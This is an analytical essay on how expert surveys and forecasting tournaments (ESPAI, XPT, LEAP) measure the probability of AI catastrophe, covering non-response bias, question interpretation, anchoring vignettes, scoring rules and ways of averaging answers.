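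The February 2026 meeting on existential risk was an invitation-only summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields. Its organizers surveyed attendees before the event and reported a median answer of 25%, but didn't publish how many declined to share their answers.

| | ESPAI 2023 | Field | 2026 summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invited | 18,459 with working addresses | 1,090 | Not published |
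| Answers | 2,778 (15%) | 111 (10%) | 59 |
| Question about catastrophe | Probability that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Agreement with statements about catastrophic risks | Probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" |
| Result | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | 77% say technical researchers should be concerned, 43% say the risks are overstated | Median 25%, mean 34% |

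Field's two percentages add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. The two answers are consistent, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but the overlap means that neither percentage can be used as a probability.

The gap between 5% and 25% is partly due to the questions. The summit question has a deadline, which should lower the answers, but it covers any cause, including a nuclear war unrelated to AI. Recruitment probably matters much more. The lowest answer from any of the 59 attendees was 5%, which was the *median* answer in the ESPAI. People who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it, and the organizers warned that their sample probably leaned toward concern.

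One critic also objected that the organizers had chosen attendees partly for a shared outlook and given them essays promoting it. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays. The essays were mainly about which risks deserve more resources, so they are more likely to have affected the answers about priorities than the 25% figure.

The 272 specialists surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if society carried on as usual. But the examples of a catastrophic outcome included a million deaths and $100 billion in losses, so a reader can't tell how much the high estimates are due to the choice of specialists and how much to the low threshold.

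### How non-response can change the result

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey have different views from the people who don't. A low response rate allows this bias but doesn't prove it exists. If the invited researchers had tossed coins to decide whether to take the ESPAI, its 2,778 respondents would represent the invited group very well.

A critic in the online discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) pointed out that some leading medical journals want response rates above 60%. Grace and colleagues cite a review of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, and about 10% would be expected for a mailing as large as theirs. The ESPAI's response rate was therefore fairly good for a survey of its size, but its respondents may still be atypical.

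A simple formula shows how much bias would matter. Suppose that people who give a high probability are *k* times as likely to reply as everyone else. Then:

true odds = observed odds / *k*

The odds are the share of people who give a high probability divided by the share who don't. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano considered a survey in which 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. The observed odds are 40/60, or 0.67. If *k* is 3, dividing by it gives true odds of 0.22 and a true share of 18%, which Christiano rounded to 20%. He thought even a *k* of 2 would be surprising, since the invitation described the topic only as AI progress. He considered 1.5 more plausible because response rates had differed by about that factor between demographic groups in the survey. With a *k* of 1.5, the true share is 31%.

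Christiano's argument supports the claim that many researchers see a substantial risk, but it gives less support to the exact median. In the ESPAI's five-category question, 57.8% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least 5%, or 1.37 for every respondent who gave it less. If these people were more than 1.37 times as likely to reply as their colleagues, which is a bias of a size Christiano considers ordinary, the true median would be below the headline 5%. Bias could also have lowered the median. Only 38% gave "extremely bad" at least 10%, but if their colleagues were about 1.6 times as likely to reply as they were, the true median would be 10% or more.

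### The case for and against the ESPAI sample

Mitchell ignored an invitation to the ESPAI because she doesn't generally answer strangers who are "asking me to do more work". She suggested that such surveys attract people with less email and people "keen to have their voices heard", who tend to be more junior.

Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Invitees with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common.

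These imbalances seem to have had little effect on the median. Of the respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%, almost the same as in the whole sample. Industry and academic researchers both had a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of those invited. Only 48% of people with 20 or more years in their field gave "extremely bad" at least 5%, which is the clearest sign that seniority matters.

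Critics worry most that people who fear AI may be more eager to take part, a bias that demographic checks can't detect. AI Impacts makes three main arguments against this concern in its FAQ.

The invitation describes the topic as "the future of AI progress" and doesn't mention risk. But it links to earlier surveys and names some of the researchers and their institutions, so some recipients could guess that the survey would ask about risk. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Response rates hardly changed, though she notes that this was not a careful experiment.

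Only about 5% of those who began answering the questions quit before the end. Grace calculates that even if those who dropped out were the least concerned 5%, and the least concerned 5% of those remaining skipped the extinction question, the median would still be 5%. Her calculation leaves out another 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing. Thomas Dietterich, who declined after reading the questions, may have been one of them. If all 492 would have given "extremely bad" less than 5%, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 57.8% to about 49%, just enough to bring the median below 5%. This is a worst case, because many of them were probably just busy.

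People who had thought little about the subject gave the same median. This is the best of the three arguments against selection bias, because that group is unlikely to include committed activists. But it doesn't rule out milder selection. A researcher who is vaguely uneasy about AI may be more inclined to take a survey about its future than a colleague who thinks the subject is hype, even if neither has thought much about it.

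People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject had a higher median, at 9%, though they may have thought about it because they were already worried. Grace and colleagues also report that 71% of this group put the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome above 10%, but that contradicts the median of 5% they report for the same question among people who had thought more. The 71% figure isn't reliable enough to cite unless they explain the discrepancy.

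Non-respondents themselves have provided little evidence. In 2024 AI Impacts gave them a link where they could explain why they had declined. Of the tens of thousands of people invited, only 12 gave an explanation. Two of them said they wanted to prevent harm they expected from such research, such as drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of other problems.

The best remedy is to choose some non-respondents at random and try much harder to reach them. The critic in the online discussion suggested inviting only about 4,000 people and offering each $100. Grace answered that a $100 offer had, if anything, lowered the response rate, but she later proposed paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect. Suppose 200 of the people chosen for this follow-up reply, and 35% of them put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 47% in the main survey. If 15% of invitees answered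 the main survey, the estimate for everyone is

0.15 × 47% + 0.85 × 35% = 36.8%

The follow-up group gets most of the weight because it represents the 85% who didn't reply at first. With 200 answers, the margin of error is about six percentage points. Some people will refuse the larger offer too, so this method reduces the bias without eliminating it.

### When groups read the question differently

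Even a perfect sample allows a fair comparison between groups only if they understand the question alike. Statisticians call this condition measurement invariance. It means that people with the same belief give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to:

P(answer, given belief and group) = P(answer, given belief)

*A Meeting Report*, an account of a 2018 OECD conference on international surveys, notes that formal tests very often reject the assumption that people in different countries understand and answer questions in the same way. The usual tests check whether answers to several questions about one topic relate to each other in the same way in each group, so researchers cannot use them on a single question about extinction.

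Testing for invariance, meaning whether groups understand a question alike, could help explain at least one gap in the ESPAI results. The median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 10% among respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who studied in North America or Europe. The group educated in Asia also expected machines to outperform people at every task about 11 years sooner, so they may really see more danger. But "severe disempowerment" may also mean something different to people who learned English as a second language or grew up under a different kind of government.

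Field's survey shows how differently AI experts can think about the subject. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek similar means, such as resources or their own survival. Only 21% of respondents said they knew the idea well or fairly well. The paper's abstract wrongly gives this figure as the share who "had heard of" it. Another 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little.

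Field also describes two worldviews. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to agree that it will have no goals of its own, that people can always switch it off, and that others exaggerate the risks. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The split may be less sharp than this suggests, because Field based it on the five of the nine statements whose answers were most strongly related.

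Someone who sees AI as a tool and answers 1% because they are sure it will never have goals has understood the question and disagrees with someone who answers 20%. But a respondent's worldview can also change what they think the question is about. For example, a person who sees AI as a tool may take "AI causing extinction" to mean people using AI as a weapon, and never consider whether a system could act on its own. When Field asked about misconceptions, one respondent said that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another stressed slow damage to society. Such people may be thinking of different events from those that safety researchers have in mind.

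Field suggests that unfamiliarity with safety research may explain much of the skepticism. Of the people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always switch AI off, compared with 41% of those who didn't. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, which could partly explain the gap. Field also randomly assigned respondents one of four articles to read, three of them warnings about technology, and respondents' views barely changed. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per article, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

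### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers can check how people read a question by having them judge the same short descriptions. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) introduced this method, called "anchoring vignettes", in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They asked people to rate themselves and then several fictional people on the same scale. Since everyone rates the same fictional people, differences in those ratings show differences in how respondents use the scale.

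Suppose two people rate how much say they have in government. Ana answers "some" and Bo answers "a little". Both then read about a villager who has no clean water and nobody to complain to. Ana says the villager also has "some" say, while Bo says "none". Ana has rated herself level with the villager and Bo has rated himself higher than the villager, so the corrected ranking puts Bo above Ana, reversing the original one.

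King and colleagues found that people in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico did, but that correcting the ratings with vignettes reversed the ranking. They also tested the method on eyesight, which doctors can measure directly. Slovaks did better than Chinese respondents on an eye chart but rated their own sight lower, and the corrected ratings agreed with the chart.

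For a survey on AI catastrophe, the vignettes would be short descriptions of futures. Respondents would say which ones count as disempowerment, then estimate its probability. In the invented example below, engineers and safety researchers hold the same beliefs about what will happen.

| Future by 2100 | Probability in both groups | Engineers count it | Safety researchers count it |
|---|---|---|---|
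| AI systems kill everyone | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems seize power and keep the few survivors captive | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems run governments and armies, and people live well but can never take back control | 6% | No | Yes |
| People follow AI advice on almost everything but can overrule it | 30% | No | No |
| **Answer for "extinction or disempowerment"** | | **2%** | **8%** |

Without the vignettes, the safety researchers would seem to think the risk is four times as high. Their classifications show that the groups are estimating the probability of different sets of futures.

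In a real survey, both readings would appear in each group. Suppose 80 of 100 engineers read the question narrowly, excluding the comfortable future, and 20 read it broadly, including it. Among 100 safety researchers, 20 read it narrowly and 80 broadly. If people with the narrow reading answer 2% and those with the broad reading answer 8%, the engineers' mean is 3.2% and the safety researchers' is 6.8%. The gap disappears when the analyst compares people with the same reading. If safety researchers instead answered 12% with the narrow reading and 18% with the broad one, their mean would be 16.8%. The groups would then differ by 13.6 points, and a 10-point gap would remain among people with the same reading, which the difference in readings could not explain.

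*Anchoring Vignettes* sets out the method's two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people apply the same standard to the vignettes as to the main question. A respondent violates this if they include the comfortable future when classifying the vignettes but picture only killer robots when estimating the probability. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone pictures the same situation when they read a vignette. But people who see AI as a tool may read that "AI systems run governments and armies", assume that somebody is secretly giving the orders, and classify the future as a human dictatorship. The vignette should therefore state that no person or group controls the systems.

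People in the same group also read questions differently, so comparing group averages isn't enough. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage*, which uses evidence from Qatar, notes that even sex, education and work status can affect how people use a scale. Designers should record how each respondent classifies the vignettes, and they can save time by choosing vignettes on which people are likely to disagree. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (King and Wand, 2007) develops methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes.

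A survey can also use vignettes to enforce a definition. Respondents would read what the survey means by lasting AI control, classify three or four described futures, see which ones the definition covers, and then give a probability. A random half should instead classify the futures after giving their probability, because describing a future may make it seem more likely. Neither order shows whether two people who answer 5% mean the same thing by it, so the designer still needs to test the answer format.

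### Which expertise is relevant

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting AI, and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect its future. Estimating the risk well requires judging how capable AI will become, whether people will be able to control it, how governments will react, and whether anyone would survive the worst outcomes. AI researchers have the clearest advantage on the first question. Specialists in nuclear war or pandemics know more about how societies survive disasters, and skilled forecasters have more practice at turning scattered evidence into a probability.

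In the XPT, experts on nuclear and biological risks gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a median probability of 2%, and generalists in existential risk gave it 4.75%. Both medians are closer to the AI experts' 3% than to the superforecasters' 0.38%. The three expert medians are hard to distinguish because the 95% confidence interval for AI experts runs from 0.49% to 10% and there were only 15 generalists.

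Choosing respondents for their knowledge also selects for their opinions. People who study extinction usually started because they thought it was a serious possibility, while people who build AI have usually concluded that building it is worthwhile. To separate what people learn from what they believed beforehand, researchers could survey new PhD students before they specialize and again several years later. If the students who go into AI safety gave higher probabilities of catastrophe in the first survey, selection explains at least part of the gap between safety researchers and others.

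Until someone does this, a designer has no good reason to treat one kind of expert as the standard for the others. A better design draws random samples from separate lists of AI researchers, safety researchers, forecasters and disaster specialists, gives them all the same question and vignettes, and publishes a result for each group. It invites people who belong on two lists only once and records both memberships.

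## Discussion, incentives and scoring for answers that cannot yet be checked

AI Impacts has offered researchers $50 to take the ESPAI, but the payment doesn't depend on how carefully they answer, and nobody will ever tell them how accurate their answers were.

Forecasting tournaments give people a reason to take care by scoring their answers. For events that either happen or don't, organizers often use the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes the probability is *p* but reports *q* can expect a score of

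*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The reported number affects only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. Forecasters therefore do best, on average, by reporting what they believe.

Nobody could be paid for correctly forecasting human extinction. Even for rare events that leave survivors, the Brier score gives forecasters little incentive to be precise about small probabilities. A forecaster who believes 0.38% but reports 3% worsens their expected score by only 0.0262², or about 0.0007, on a scale where an answer of 50% always scores 0.25.

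Scoring makes people somewhat more accurate on ordinary questions. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They told one random group that the five most accurate forecasters would each win $100, and another that five people chosen by lot would. The typical forecaster in the accuracy group was more accurate than the typical one in the lottery group by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and spent 41 minutes on the survey instead of 37. Even the lottery group spent more than twice the 15 minutes that the ESPAI takes, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy people lose when they hurry.

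### Estimating, discussing and estimating again

A designer who can't score an answer can still get people to work harder on it. In structured elicitation, experts answer separately, exchange reasons and then revise. Delphi studies are one version. Another is the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, describe how it works:

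1. Each expert researches the question alone, then anonymously gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, with reasons.
2. Everyone sees a chart of the group's estimates and the reasons behind them.
3. The group discusses the differences and looks for reasons why the event might or might not happen.
4. Each expert gives a second anonymous estimate.
5. The organizer combines the second estimates with a formula, so the group doesn't have to agree.

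Discussing a question about AI catastrophe can reveal misreadings as well as new arguments. An engineer who answered 0.5% may learn that a colleague's 10% includes futures in which people live comfortably but can't take back control from AI. If the engineer then moves to 6%, they may have changed how they read the question, not what they expect to happen. The second estimate is still the better measure, provided everyone now has the same outcome in mind. Survey designers should keep both estimates and ask people why they changed their answers.

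Some of the evidence for the protocol comes from predicting whether published social science findings will replicate. In a validation study published in 2023, groups using a version of the protocol classified 84% of the findings correctly. This shows that the whole procedure can work on questions whose answers can be checked, but not how much the discussion contributed. Hanea and colleagues consider the second estimates better because people have weighed the evidence again and heard objections. They say more research is needed on whether giving bounds improves the best estimate, though many researchers think it does.

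The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that gives some experts more weight than others. The organizer adds "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers are known or soon will be. An expert who gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities should capture the true value about 18 times, and the method gives more weight to experts who do this with narrow ranges. Experts who do badly may get no weight. Hanea and colleagues report that weighting by performance has produced more accurate and better-calibrated results than equal weighting, but only for quantities such as prices or populations. Testing experts on the probabilities of events takes many more seed questions, especially when the events are rare. Suppose one expert gives each of 20 unrelated events a 3% chance and another gives each a 0.38% chance. The first expert's forecasts imply a 54% chance that none of the events happens, and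 the second's imply a 93% chance, so seeing none happen would be weak evidence about which expert is better. With 100 events the chances are 5% and 68%, so the same result would be much more informative. But there is no such set of events similar to AI catastrophe, and seed questions about AI benchmarks would measure a different skill.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT demanded far more of its participants than a survey does. It ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. In four stages, participants made their own forecasts, worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, joined mixed teams, and then considered another team's arguments. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that there were 59 questions and that participants typically spent dozens of hours on them. The organizers paid bonuses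 for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy.

By the end, the median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, only 29 of whom answered. According to Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, both groups nevertheless gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks.

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, and neither side moved the other much. Months of argument had some effect, as the AI experts' median had started at 6%. In their 2025 account of the tournament, Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They support this by noting that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-range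 forecasts but not especially extreme short-range ones. This fits their explanation, but people who expect AI to become dangerous only after 2040 would produce the same pattern.

The format may also have made agreement harder. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, one participant recalled that feedback took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another had wanted calls to discuss the disagreements, since comment threads seemed unsuited to such complex topics. But a better format probably wouldn't have produced agreement. The institute's later project with skeptical and concerned forecasters was much smaller and focused on AI alone, and it still left the two groups far apart.

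The participants' continued disagreement isn't a failure of measurement, and it suggests that most had real beliefs to report. If they had made up their numbers on the spot, as some survey respondents do, months of counterarguments should have moved them more. Their persistence is less convincing as evidence for the exact numbers, because people who have defended an estimate in front of teammates may be reluctant to abandon it.

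Participants also saw other people's estimates before giving their own. The background material for the AI questions listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results, four of which were 5%. One participant suspected that colleagues had treated the 10% estimates from well-known people worried about AI as the highest respectable answer. The list can't have influenced everyone equally, since the superforecasters saw it too and ended up below 0.5%. But there was no group without the list, so nobody can tell what the experts would have said otherwise. Survey designers should withhold published estimates until everyone has given a first answer, or show them beforehand only to a random half.

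Two features of the expert group make its median harder to generalize. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a community where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A long tournament gets more careful answers from those who stay, but it gives people many more chances to drop out than a 15-minute survey does.

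### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

For questions about years after 2030, the XPT used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and those whose predictions came closest got the best scores. These predictions can be scored without waiting to learn what actually happens.

The idea relies on people expecting others to think carefully. Karger and colleagues illustrate it with Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could each say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Any of these wins if all three choose it, so they might settle for 0, which takes no effort. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always models the question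 seriously, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer, then Bob and Charlie have to do that work too if they want to match her.

The last assumption does not hold for AI catastrophe. In the XPT, two groups of careful people had median forecasts of 0.38% and 3%, so predicting a group's forecast depended partly on knowing who was in it.

The method did well when Karger and colleagues tested it. In their experiment with the $100 prizes, a third group competed to come closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. This group's best guesses were as accurate as those of people competing to predict the actual outcomes, but its full ranges were slightly less accurate. However, the superforecasters were the most accurate group in the study, so anyone who predicted their forecasts well was bound to be fairly close to the truth. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the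 method rewards accuracy or conformity when the panel is wrong.

A question from the XPT shows what could happen then. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. Suppose the organizers had scored two people on that question, using squared differences:

| Forecast | Score against the superforecasters' 2.3% | Score against what happened |
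|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The person who agreed with the superforecasters gets a perfect reciprocal score but a terrible accuracy score. That person beats the dissenter on reciprocal scoring, even though the dissenter was much closer to the truth.

This matters for the XPT because its best reciprocal scorers gave lower estimates of the risk:

| Median probability of AI-caused extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
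|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score (16 people) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score (5 people) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

This is weak evidence that the better forecasters are less worried. Hadshar and the institute say that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but that nobody knows whether this extends to long-range ones. They also found that the superforecasters predicted experts' answers no better than the experts did. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a small community and have often discussed forecasts with one another.

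There is also a mechanical explanation. People tend to assume that others think as they do, and the strongest believers in AI risk did overestimate other people's forecasts. Suppose a group's median is 3% and everyone guesses that it matches their own forecast. Someone who puts the risk at 20% misses by 17 percentage points and someone who puts it at 0% misses by three, so the less worried person gets the better score whatever the true risk is.

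Researchers could test this on questions that now have answers and that most participants got badly wrong. If people with high reciprocal scores were closer to the truth on those questions too, the scores measure more than knowledge of the prevailing view. Until researchers have done this, a designer can use reciprocal scoring to encourage effort, but shouldn't use the scores to decide whose probability of catastrophe to trust.

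### The LEAP question about other panelists

In November 2025 a similar scoring method led to a dispute over LEAP, the institute's monthly survey of AI experts. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario.

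The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. They expect 90% of the panel to say it happened if it did, and 10% to say so if it didn't.

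| What the panelist reports | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress | Stated directly | 20% |
| Average share expected to choose "rapid" | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% | 26% |
| Most likely share | The share if progress isn't rapid | 10% |

The institute scores these answers by squared error, which makes 26% the best answer to the question it asked. But a panelist who is certain that progress won't be rapid, and expects 26% of the panel to wrongly judge that it was, would give the same answer. The predicted share is sure to equal a panelist's probability of rapid progress only if everyone on the panel will judge correctly.

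Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied to Bouchard that asking about the panel's future verdict lets the institute reward good forecasts of something that has no objective measure. The motive is reasonable, but it doesn't turn the answers into probabilities. By early December the institute had corrected its report. In the current version, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

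The correction fixed only the description, so the 23% may still be an average of answers to different questions. A superforecaster on the panel admitted answering as if the question asked for a probability, and others probably did the same. The institute could avoid this confusion by first asking for each panelist's own probability, without scoring it, and then for the share of the panel, which it can score in 2030.

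Bouchard originally objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the "slow" scenario, AI handled about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, so no option described stagnation. Murphy answered that "best matching" covered slower futures too, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. Both reactions suggest that the question should have included a scenario in which AI stayed as it was in 2025.

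### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

No group has a track record on AI catastrophe, but several have one on AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 XPT questions, out of 172, that had known answers by 2025. On four AI questions, participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

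| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The four errors are not independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have made all four. Participants did not underestimate technology in general, since they expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world had by 2024.

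Overall, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The typical member of each group did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. But people who worked harder or knew more were much more accurate than the public. The typical member of the public would have ranked at the 3rd percentile of XPT participants.

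ESPAI forecasts have also tended to be late. In 2016, respondents gave AI an even chance of writing good high-school essays by 2026, and chatbots were doing so by 2023. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave several milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028, including an AI system that could download and fine-tune a language model by itself. By the end of 2025, AI systems were outscoring human experts on a set of machine-learning problems that included fine-tuning a language model. A milestone reached before its 50% date doesn't necessarily mean the forecast was wrong, since half of all milestones should be reached early if the forecasts are good. A fairer test is to add up the probabilities respondents gave to AI doing each of the 39 tasks by the end of 2026, and compare the total with the number of tasks AI can do by then. If the total is 12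 and AI can do 20 of the tasks, respondents were too cautious.

Forecasters did better over a single year. The research group Epoch AI reviewed predictions that 421 people made about 2025, mostly after hearing of the survey through a newsletter or social media:

| Question about 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
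| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters came close on some benchmarks but were off by a factor of about two on revenue and three on public concern. OpenAI also raised its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance.

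### From AI progress to catastrophe

Three-quarters of these 421 people gave at least a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome. Their good forecasts of benchmarks lend only limited support to this view, because they were extending recent trends by one year. They did worse on revenue, dangerous uses and public reactions, which are closer to what a forecast of catastrophe requires. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

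The XPT allows a more direct check because the same people answered both short-term and long-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the questions resolved so far and their estimates of long-term risks.

The experts have a better forecasting record on AI than the superforecasters. The experts gave the olympiad result a probability almost four times as high, which is a reason to trust them more about how fast AI will improve. This should also affect estimates of extinction, since the risk from advanced AI depends on whether it arrives. In a survey after the tournament, Hadshar and the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning cheap AI that can replace all human labor, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1% on this assumption,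 compared with 0.225% for AI-caused extinction without it. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Even if the superforecasters are entirely wrong about the arrival of such AI, the two groups would still differ sixfold on the risk of extinction once it arrives, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about that risk.

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. Humanity's survival until then will barely distinguish the experts from the superforecasters, because both groups' median forecasts put the chance of AI causing extinction by then near zero (0.02% for the experts and 0.0001% for the superforecasters). A question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists should be more informative. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favor the experts by nine to one, though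 only on the question of when such AI arrives.

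## Combining, comparing and reporting the answers

The 1,321 answers to the main ESPAI question have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A writer can make AI researchers look fairly calm by quoting only the median, or rather alarmed by quoting only the mean.

The difference comes from a minority of very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports individual answers from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. About one respondent in twenty therefore answered 70% or more, and these answers alone add at least 3.5 points to the mean. The lower half of the answers were all 5% or less, so they added at most 2.5 points, and the upper half must have averaged at least 27%.

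The choice of statistic can reverse a comparison. The language models in Kauk's study had a higher median than the researchers but a lower mean.

The median can also hide a change between surveys. In ESPAI, the median probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but Grace and colleagues report that the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

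### What each average is for

Suppose five researchers answer 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median is the middle answer, 5%, and the mean is 15.2%. A third option is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 60% means odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The analyst multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back into a probability:

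(0.0001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.1111 × 1.5)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0245

0.0245 / 1.0245 ≈ 2.4%

Changing one answer at a time shows what each average responds to:

| Change to the five answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds, as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 15.2% | 2.4% |
| 60% becomes 90% | 5% | 21.2% | 3.4% |
| 0.01% becomes 0.0001% | 5% | 15.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% becomes 0% | 5% | 15.2% | 0% |

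The median is the best single number for describing a group's opinion. A few careless or extreme answers hardly affect it, but for the same reason it doesn't show how worried the most worried people are.

The mean is more useful to a decision-maker who doesn't know whom to trust. If an official thinks each of the five researchers is equally likely to be right, the official's own probability should be 15.2%. The researcher who answered 60% accounts for 12 of those 15.2 points, so the mean depends heavily on whether that person meant 60% or was just expressing uncertainty.

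The geometric mean of odds compares answers by the ratios of their odds, so 0.01% is about as far from 1% as 1% is from 50%. Its main attraction is that the result is the same whether the analyst combines the answers before or after updating on new evidence. If a discovery triples everyone's odds, the combined odds also triple, and the combined probability rises from 2.4% to 6.9%. The order does matter for the arithmetic mean. Updating the five answers first gives a mean of 24.7%, but tripling the odds of the original mean gives 35%.

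This method has a serious drawback for estimates of extinction risk. Very small answers strongly affect the result, and the experiment with college graduates suggests that these answers may also be the least reliable.

Zeros are an even bigger problem, because a single 0% makes the combined probability zero whatever the other answers are. An answer of 100% has infinite odds. The ESPAI answers include both, so the analyst has to replace them to calculate a result. If one respondent in twenty typed 0, treating those zeros as 0.1% instead of 0.0001% would raise the combined odds by about 40%. If one in five did, the same change would quadruple them. Anyone who publishes a geometric mean of odds should say how they replaced the zeros and show the result with a different replacement value.

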